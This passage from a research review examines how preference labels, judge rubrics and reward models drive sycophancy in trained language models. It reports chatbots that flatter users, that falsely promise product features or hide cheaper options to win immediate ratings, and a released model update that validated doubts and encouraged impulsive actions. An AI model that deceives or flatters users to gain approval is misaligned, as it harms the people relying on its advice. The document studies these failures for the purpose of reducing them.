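where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. As N grows, U^(N−1) shrinks towards zero for all but the highest-ranked answers.

### A worked example

In the previous section's example of hypothetical protocols, 30 percent of endorsing answers cited made-up studies so persuasive that the answers won almost every comparison. Suppose the starting policy endorses the ten-percent claim in 20 percent of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Then 6 percent of all its answers are endorsements citing made-up studies, 14 percent are plain endorsements and 80 percent are corrections.

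If the reward model fits the raters exactly, persuasive endorsements rank above corrections and plain endorsements rank below them. Best-of-N picks an endorsement if the draws include a persuasive one, or if they are all plain:

P(endorsement) = 1 − 0.94^N + 0.14^N.

The policy's sycophancy rate is 20 percent for N = 1, 13.6 percent for N = 2, 22.0 percent for N = 4 and 62.8 percent for N = 16. Light selection lowers the rate by removing the plain endorsements, but heavier selection raises it, sharply by N = 16, because it picks the responses with made-up studies.

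The table compares the old protocol, the new one, and the new one with a reference text that exposes the studies. The training columns use the formula from Theorem 1.

| Protocol | Label accuracy | Reward gap | Endorsement after training, s = 0.1 | s = 1 | s = 5 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 42.6% | +0.88 | 21.8% | 79.1% | Over 99% | 62.8% |
| New | 53.1% | +0.40 | 21.1% | 78.9% | Over 99% | 62.8% |
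| New, with reference text | 64.5% | −0.65 | 19.0% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 62.8% |

The new protocol halved the reward gap, but at s = 1 it reduced endorsement by only 0.2 points. The reference text reduced endorsement much more at that strength. At s = 5, even the policy trained with the reference text was more sycophantic than the starting policy, because the persuasive endorsements still scored slightly above the corrections.

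Best-of-N gives the same result for all three protocols because none of them changes the order of the answers. If the reference text had persuaded a few more raters, so that the made-up studies won 45 percent of comparisons instead of 60, every endorsement would rank below every correction, and best-of-16 would almost never pick an endorsement. Real corrections vary in quality, so real results would change less abruptly, but an evaluator who tests only one strength could still miss a large effect or mistake a temporary one for a lasting improvement.

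The starting policy matters just as much. If it endorsed the claim only once in 1,000 answers, training with the new labels at s = 1 would raise that rate to 1.5 percent instead of 78.9 percent. A very large N removes some of the protection that a low starting rate gives, since 4,096 draws would contain about four endorsements on average.

### Does the reward gap predict behaviour?

Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction with public models. They sorted prompts by whether a reward model's gap was positive or negative, then used the same reward model for best-of-N selection among responses from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap.

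This is partly to be expected of any reward model, since it selects the answers it scores highest. But the researchers measured the gap on answers that one model wrote under instructions to endorse or correct the user, and it still predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers. This second finding is more informative, and it means an evaluator can use the gap as an inexpensive check before paying for training.

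They also found that a version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from. This comparison of two public checkpoints does not isolate how much of the increase came from biased labels.

### Mixed results from Claude 2

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tracked three kinds of sycophancy while optimising against the preference model used to train Claude 2. That model was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. They measured how much the assistant's feedback on an argument depended on whether the user liked it, how much a user's suggested answer changed the assistant's accuracy, and how often the assistant repeated a user's false attribution of a poem.

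Best-of-N selection from up to 32 answers reduced the effect of suggested answers and the repetition of false attributions. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same preference model, both biased feedback and the repetition of false attributions increased. The two methods used different prompts, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but a protocol that performs well under best-of-N also needs to be tested with training.

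The researchers also began every conversation the preference model scored with a request for truthful answers and an agreement to provide them. With this change, best-of-N selection gave consistently less sycophantic answers than it did with the ordinary preference model. Selection with the ordinary model had still reduced some kinds of sycophancy compared with no selection, so a fall from the starting level is weak evidence that the labels were good.

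The researchers used the 266 misconceptions to measure how much a better scorer could reduce sycophancy. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each prompt, and used different scorers to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the answers picked by the Claude 2 preference model were sycophantic. An idealised scorer, or oracle, that always preferred a truthful answer reduced this to about 25 percent.

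The oracle's remaining 25 percent presumably came from prompts on which none of the 4,096 answers refuted the misconception. Better labels could not have helped there, because selection can't produce an answer the policy never gives. The other 50 points are what perfect scoring could have added in this set-up. The set-up was extreme, with a deliberately sycophantic policy and very heavy selection, and the models are now several generations old.

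### Changing the instructions of an AI judge

In a more recent experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed only the judging instructions and measured the effect on the trained policies. They used the AI judge's scores directly as rewards, without a separate reward model.

The researchers searched 3,602 values and chose 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one rubric that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. For example, the rubric that emphasised social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

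They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, separately under each of the 40 rubrics and under a neutral one. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt from the policy and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, they tested every policy on the same 3,000-plus prompts, using their validity grader, whose prompt differed from the judge's.

| Judge's rubric | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
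|---|---|
| Value emphasised (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Opposite emphasised (average of 20) | 36.93% |

The gap between the emphasised and opposite rubrics was 2.95 points and had the same sign for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500. It had not levelled off by step 1,000, so longer training might have produced a larger effect.

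This is good evidence that judging instructions can change a policy's behaviour, but the effect is modest even though the researchers picked the values to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The comparison between the neutral and opposite rubrics is more relevant to a company trying to improve on neutral instructions, and that difference was only about one point. However, the opposite rubrics did not specifically ask for accuracy, and human raters may respond to instructions differently from an AI judge.

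### Sycophancy before preference training

All of these experiments concern preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) asked how sycophantic models already were before that stage in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three open models whose developers have released a checkpoint from each stage of training. One test counted how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user argued for a specific wrong one. Another counted how often it agreed with users' opinions, and the third measured validation and evasiveness in its personal advice.

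Each cell gives the score before and after preference training, in percent. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validation and evasiveness | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

In every case, the score before preference training was at least 92 percent of the score after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. OLMo 3's largest single rise in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

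The 92 percent figure somewhat overstates the importance of the earlier stages, because a model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50 percent on the opinion test. If we subtract 50 points from both scores, Tülu 3's score before preference training was 83 percent of its later one. Averages can also hide large changes. Among OLMo 3's answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, preference training raised the share that validated the person from 74.0 to 87.6 percent and lowered the share that accepted the person's account of the situation from 87.7 to 70.5 percent.

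### A conflicting result for the same model

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training on OLMo 3. They asked 1,000 exam questions that every model answered correctly at first, then raised 11 kinds of objection, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent after. For Tülu 3 the rate fell slightly, which agrees with Yang and colleagues.

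The studies used different objections, which may explain much of their disagreement about OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues had users argue for a particular wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation, and the model already gave way 60.5 percent of the time before preference training. Most of Blank and colleagues' objections offered no alternative answer, so the starting rate was low and had more room to rise.

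Yao and colleagues found a similar division. The base models they tested were already influenced by claims in a prompt, and more by a professor's than by an unreliable stranger's. But base models mostly kept their answers under a bare objection, while every later version changed its answers more often. This tendency peaked after supervised fine-tuning in the Tülu 3 family but kept growing through preference training in OLMo 2, so its origin seems to depend on the training recipe.

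The result from Blank and colleagues also suggests that accurate labels do not guarantee a more accurate policy. In the OLMo 3 preference data, when exactly one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. Although the labels on these pairs favoured correcting the user, the trained policy accepted false premises more often.

The researchers traced the increase to the models that wrote the answers. Half of the main preference data paired a preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with a rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. In response to objections, the large model switched 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs apparently taught the policy to behave more like the large model, even in situations the pairs did not cover. The policy switched 35 percent of the time when trained on only this half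 of the data, and 0.6 percent of the time when trained on the same half with the labels reversed.

Nobody has found a small group of pairs responsible for the effect. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspicious pairs without reducing it, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports only a slight reduction after removing 30,000. An evaluator who compares protocols should therefore record which model wrote each answer. If better-informed raters choose a more capable model's answers more often, and that model gives in more easily to objections, the new protocol could increase one form of sycophancy while reducing another.

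### How much a labelling protocol could change

Yang and colleagues found that preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine cases, by about four points. Labels that merely stopped adding sycophancy would therefore reduce it by about four points in those cases and not at all in the other five. This is a reasonable guess at what a modest improvement in the labels could achieve with similar training recipes.

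A better label set might have changed the policy more than the one used did. Preference training can also take sycophancy below its starting level, as it did on the first test for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, by more than five points each. The reversed labels in the experiment by Blank and colleagues moved the policy much further, from 12 percent to 0.6 percent. No company would use those labels, since they reward the weaker model's answers, but they show that the preference stage can have a large effect in either direction.

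The three recipes also provide little evidence about human raters. The preference data for OLMo 3 came mainly from pairing responses from strong and weak models or from a GPT model's choices, and the data for Tülu 3 came from a GPT judge. Human labels may still have influenced the earlier stages indirectly. Yang and colleagues note that much of the supervised fine-tuning data came from leading commercial models, which had gone through preference training. All three models have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

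Another reason to expect modest effects from the preference stage alone is that it uses less data than supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning used 43 times as many examples as preference training for SmolLM3, 17 times as many for OLMo 3 and 7 times as many for Tülu 3. A company could extend the benefit of better labels by using a reward model trained on them to choose answers for supervised fine-tuning, but that would be a different experiment from changing the preference stage alone.

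Detecting a fall in sycophancy from 40 to 37 percent would take about 4,100 independent answers from each policy, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Giving both policies the same prompts lowers this number.

### Why user approval is a poor outcome measure

Judging a protocol by whether people like the resulting assistant can be misleading. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

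OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A small group of users tried the new version before release and seemed to like it. Standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

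OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem. But it does show that approval can stay high while sycophancy gets worse. When users favour agreement, an approval score has the same bias as the labels it is meant to check.

The same problem affects comparisons between two trained policies. If raters under the baseline protocol choose between them, the policy trained on baseline labels has an advantage, because its training rewarded answers that such raters like. The evaluator can reduce this advantage by dividing the comparisons between raters under both protocols, without telling them which policy wrote which answer. She should also report results separately for prompts in which the user makes a claim. If the new policy loses only on prompts where the user is wrong, and its answers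 there match the answer key, the loss is not a reason to reject the protocol.

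## Studies that followed a change in elicitation through to training

A full test of a protocol would randomly assign raters to use it or not, then train a reward model and a policy on each group's labels. Two studies cover several of these steps. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* changed how people judged short drives in a simple computer game, then learned reward functions from their choices. Liang and colleagues compared feedback given before and after a simulated outcome, and used a language model to supply the training labels. Neither study directly targets agreement bias, but they provide some of the best evidence on how a change in elicitation affects training.

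### Judging drives in a delivery game

In the driving study, a vehicle moves around a small grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and both end the drive. Each move loses one point on plain road and two on brick. Participants learned these values by driving, then chose between pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long. Because everyone learned the same values, the researchers knew the true reward, which the learning algorithm had to recover from the choices.

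People can compare unfinished paths in at least two ways: by the score so far, or by the best final score still possible. Suppose one path goes three cells away from the destination on plain road, and the other crosses three brick cells on the only short route to it. The first path has the higher score so far, −3 compared with −6. But the vehicle on the first path still has to come back and cross the bricks, so the second path can reach a higher final score. The most common formula for learning rewards from paths assumes that people judge by the score so far. If they judge by the best possible final score instead, the algorithm will misinterpret their choices.

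The researchers tried to make people follow whichever rule the algorithm would assume. In one experiment they displayed the relevant totals beside each path. In another they taught people to calculate the totals and gave them practice with feedback. In a third they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

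To test the learned rewards, the researchers split each label set into equal parts and fitted a reward function to each part. They then worked out the best way to drive under each function and scored the result with the true points. They counted how often this score exceeded 0.9, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. They compared these counts by looking at graphs, without a statistical test.

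The percentages below show how often people's choices matched the target rule, not how often they were factually accurate. The last column compares the learned reward with the baseline group's.

| What changed | Target rule | Choices matching the rule, baseline → changed | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals on screen | Score so far | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Totals on screen | Best final score | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
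| Training | Score so far | 53.7% → 75.5% | Poor |
| Training | Best final score | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Score so far | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Best final score | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| Question only | Score so far | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Question only | Best final score | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |

Training worked even for a rule that people only partly accepted. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, trained participants averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale, but their choices matched the rule about three-quarters of the time. Raters who would rather be kind might likewise follow an instruction to put accuracy first, although participants in this study had no user to please.

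### When labels and rewards came apart

Training people to use the score so far changed their choices by 22 points, but the reward functions learned from those choices often led to poor driving. The researchers traced at least part of the problem to the pairs of paths people compared. If both paths have three moves, adding the same bonus to every move raises both totals equally. The choices therefore can't show whether a move loses a point or earns one, and a vehicle that earns a point for every move does best by never reaching its destination.

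Pairs in which one path ends early can settle the question. The researchers deliberately chose such pairs for the experiment with totals on screen, but they generated most paths at random for the training experiment. When they added 50 artificial labels on pairs in which only one path reached the destination, the learned rewards produced near-perfect driving more often for every group. Similarly, a label set with too few mixed pairs could hide an improvement in raters' judgment of false beliefs.

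The new-game experiment tested whether training transfers. After learning a rule in the delivery game, people judged paths in a spaceship game with different point values. Those who had learned to use the score so far still applied it, but training in the best final score had no measurable effect on the new choices. People with this training found it harder to focus and rated themselves as less able to work out the totals, although they agreed with their rule more. The researchers suspect fatigue, and the baseline group already followed the rule 73 percent of the time, which left less room for improvement.

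The learned reward nevertheless improved in that condition. The improvement could be due to chance, or the labels may have changed in ways that the average percentage doesn't show. Finding no effect on the labels therefore doesn't prove that a protocol will have no effect later.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. It moved choices about ten points towards the score so far but did not reliably move them towards the best final score. The paper's summary table lists a small, non-significant rise in choices matching the best final score, but the detailed figures show a fall of 1.2 points.

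Results were even less consistent in a version where tunnels sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly by chance. One question was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but it instead made their choices fit a rule about the quality of the decision. Instructions meant to reduce agreement bias could also have side effects, so an evaluator should measure more than the intended change.

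### How much weight the driving results can bear

Most of these experiments were very small. The training and question experiments had nine or ten people per group, each judging about 50 pairs. If the intra-rater correlation were 0.1, as in the earlier sample-size example, the ten-point rise from changing the question would have a standard error of about eight points. The rise is significant in the paper's tests, but those tests assume that each choice is independent.

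Exclusion rates also differed between groups. In the training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the baseline group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned the best-final-score rule. People could be removed for choosing a path that hit a sheep over a path that didn't, so the labels partly determined who stayed in.

The experiment with totals on screen was larger, with 39 to 43 people per group, but the groups judged different pairs. Pairs in which one path ended early, which are especially informative, accounted for 46 percent of the labels in the score-so-far group, 41 percent in the best-final-score group and 21 percent in the baseline group. This difference may explain part of the improvement in the learned rewards. The later experiments avoided the problem by giving every group the same pairs.

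### Feedback after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues studied chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot has access to the features of three products, but the customer doesn't. The customer has a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and questions the chatbot before buying one product or none.

The researchers measured how well the purchase turned out, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If 8K resolution is required and two televisions have it, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77. The researchers measured satisfaction separately, as a rating of the chatbot's service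 from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

The language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes and compared the service of two chatbots. With immediate feedback, it gave its preference right after the conversations and purchases. With partial hindsight, it first received information on whether the product it had bought met the requirement. With oracle hindsight, it first received the full information. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

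A chatbot can get a higher immediate rating by falsely promising that a television has 8K resolution, but a simulator that isn't given the chatbot's claims will still show that the television lacks 8K. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, but lying about a bad outcome won't improve it.

Hindsight has to extend far enough to include the important consequences. Liang and colleagues prove a limit for a rater who sees N steps of the outcome and whose choices follow the usual formula. If each later step counts for a factor γ less, and rewards range from r_min to r_max, the unseen consequences can change the difference between two options by at most

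γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.38 after 30. A short simulation therefore guarantees little about advice whose harm appears late, such as recommending that someone buy a brain-training course that turns out months later to have done nothing.

### Results for PPO and DPO

The researchers trained some chatbots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that uses a reward model, and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not need one. The table gives the shopping results for Llama 2 7B.

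| Method | Feedback used for training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |

After training on immediate feedback, the chatbots got nearly perfect ratings but left simulated customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Training on hindsight feedback raised true utility by 0.89 points with PPO and 0.69 with DPO. It also lowered satisfaction, but the score of 0.41 still corresponds to about 3.8 out of 5. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate feedback also led to higher immediate satisfaction and lower utility.

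The simulator did not have to be very capable. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small chatbot model itself, PPO with hindsight still reached a utility of 0.12.

Training with partial hindsight still let a chatbot mislead customers about products they did not buy. It told one customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 model also had them. The customer would later learn that the dishwasher had the racks but not that a cheaper model did too, so this feedback could not penalise the omission. A protocol that shows raters only the consequences of the advice a user followed has a similar gap.

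The benefits extended somewhat beyond shopping. TruthfulQA, a set of commonly misunderstood questions, was used to test whether a model preferred a true answer to a false one. Models trained with hindsight on the shopping task were more accurate on it than those trained on immediate feedback, although the paper shows this only in a graph. The study's closest measure of sycophancy came from another benchmark, which measured how much a model's answers change with the user's preferences. Lower scores are better, and Llama 3 8B scored 0.685 before the shopping training, 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight. These differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error.

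### The human study

Two hundred people then took part in a shopping experiment, half using a Llama 3 8B chatbot trained by DPO on immediate feedback and half using one trained with partial hindsight. They asked about a product's features and price, received answers the model had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

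| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the chatbots were almost identical, even though one led to much worse purchases. This supports the central claim that immediate satisfaction ratings can fail to reveal harmful advice. The experiment used only ten shopping scenarios, but the hindsight-trained model consistently had higher true utility and later ratings across them.

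These people evaluated finished policies and did not produce the training labels. In a separate check, 30 people compared the two chatbots in each of ten training scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model in all ten. With so few scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be about 70 percent. The description of this check also doesn't mention simulated outcomes, so the check supports the immediate labels more than the hindsight ones.

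The study therefore provides strong evidence about policies but little about the earlier measurements. Liang and colleagues don't report how often each kind of feedback favoured the truthful chatbot, or how the PPO reward models scored true and false claims. The customers also had requirements rather than mistaken beliefs. A chatbot that invents a feature tells the customer what she hopes to hear, which resembles sycophancy. But the study doesn't test whether the chatbot would correct a false belief.

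### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) is a useful example of how to compare two ways of collecting human labels. Annotators first rated each of two answers on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then said which answer was better and by how much, and gave a reason. Both formats used the same prompts and answers, and three to five people judged most pairs.

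The best reward model trained on the ratings scored 93.0 percent on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, and the best one trained only on the preferences scored 92.7. A version of the preference model that ignored how strongly annotators preferred an answer scored 91.5, so how the researchers used the preferences mattered more than whether they trained on ratings or preferences.

They also converted the ratings into preferences by treating the answer rated more helpful as the winner. Further training the same rating-based reward model on the original preferences gave a score of 93.7, compared with 92.9 for the converted ones. The difference was larger when they trained policies by DPO. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness that uses an AI judge, the policy trained on the original preferences scored 40.4 and the one trained on the converted ratings scored 32.6. Two label sets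 that produce similar reward models may therefore produce policies that differ more, although DPO did not use those reward models.

The match was imperfect because annotators always gave their ratings before their preferences, so the ratings may have influenced the preferences. Equal ratings also produce no winner, so the original and converted label sets probably contained somewhat different pairs. An evaluator could improve the design by randomising the order of the two tasks and training on the same pairs for both label sets.

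Wang and colleagues also had a language model classify the annotators' reasons. Only 1.4 percent mentioned matching the user's beliefs or style. That doesn't rule out agreement bias, because people may not know or admit that agreement swayed them. In Wu's experiment, most people justified a choice they had not made.

### Guidelines and tools for human raters

A small experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested protocols closer to those that might reduce agreement bias. The same annotators labelled pairs under three protocols. In the simplest, they saw only the conversation and two answers. The second added AI-written notes on the task, including what a good answer needed and guidelines for judging it. The full protocol also gave annotators search engines and AI assistants, and required them to search when a task involved checking facts.

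The researchers started with a reward model that had an average benchmark score of 71.0 and trained a version of it on each group of labels. The score rose by 0.4 points with the simplest protocol, 1.1 with the notes and 3.2 with the full protocol. This is encouraging for protocols that supply evidence, because the reward model also benefited.

However, each protocol covered a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before annotators relabelled the pairs. The 0.7-point advantage of the notes over the simplest protocol could therefore be mostly noise, but the further 2.1 points from the full protocol are harder to explain that way. Annotators probably also spent longer on each pair when they had to search, so extra effort may account for some of the gain. The experiment did not measure label accuracy or whether the reward models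 favoured users' false beliefs.

### Comparisons that concern agreement bias

The evidence on agreement bias is less complete. Shapira and colleagues did not test their conjecture about labels from the person who wrote the prompt, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three public label sets they compared.

Their experiment with an AI judge traced agreement bias further, from the judge's rubric to the trained policy. Twenty rubrics emphasised a value chosen to favour sycophancy, and 19 of them led to more inappropriate agreement at the end of training than the neutral rubric did on average. The effect of the instructions therefore persisted through training, but the experiment used no human raters. Results from one AI judge may not even apply to another, since when three models produced labels under Anthropic's constitution, one model's labels rewarded sycophancy and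 another's penalised it.

The table shows which of the four measurements are available for each comparison. A dash means the study did not report that measurement.

| Study and change | Labels from | Accuracy on known answers | Agreement shift | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*: totals, training or question | People | – (fit to a chosen rule) | – | Usually better, judged by the driving it produced | Driving in the game only |
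| Liang and colleagues: feedback before or after an outcome | Language model | – | – | – | Higher true utility with hindsight |
| Wang and colleagues: ratings or preferences | People | – | – | Nearly equal | Better with original preferences than converted ratings |
| Liu and colleagues: notes and tools | People | – | – | Better with the full protocol | – |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues: three existing label sets | People | – | – (preference for validation only) | – | – |
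| Bhattacharjee and colleagues: judge's rubric | Language model | – | – | None used | 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement with emphasised than opposite values |
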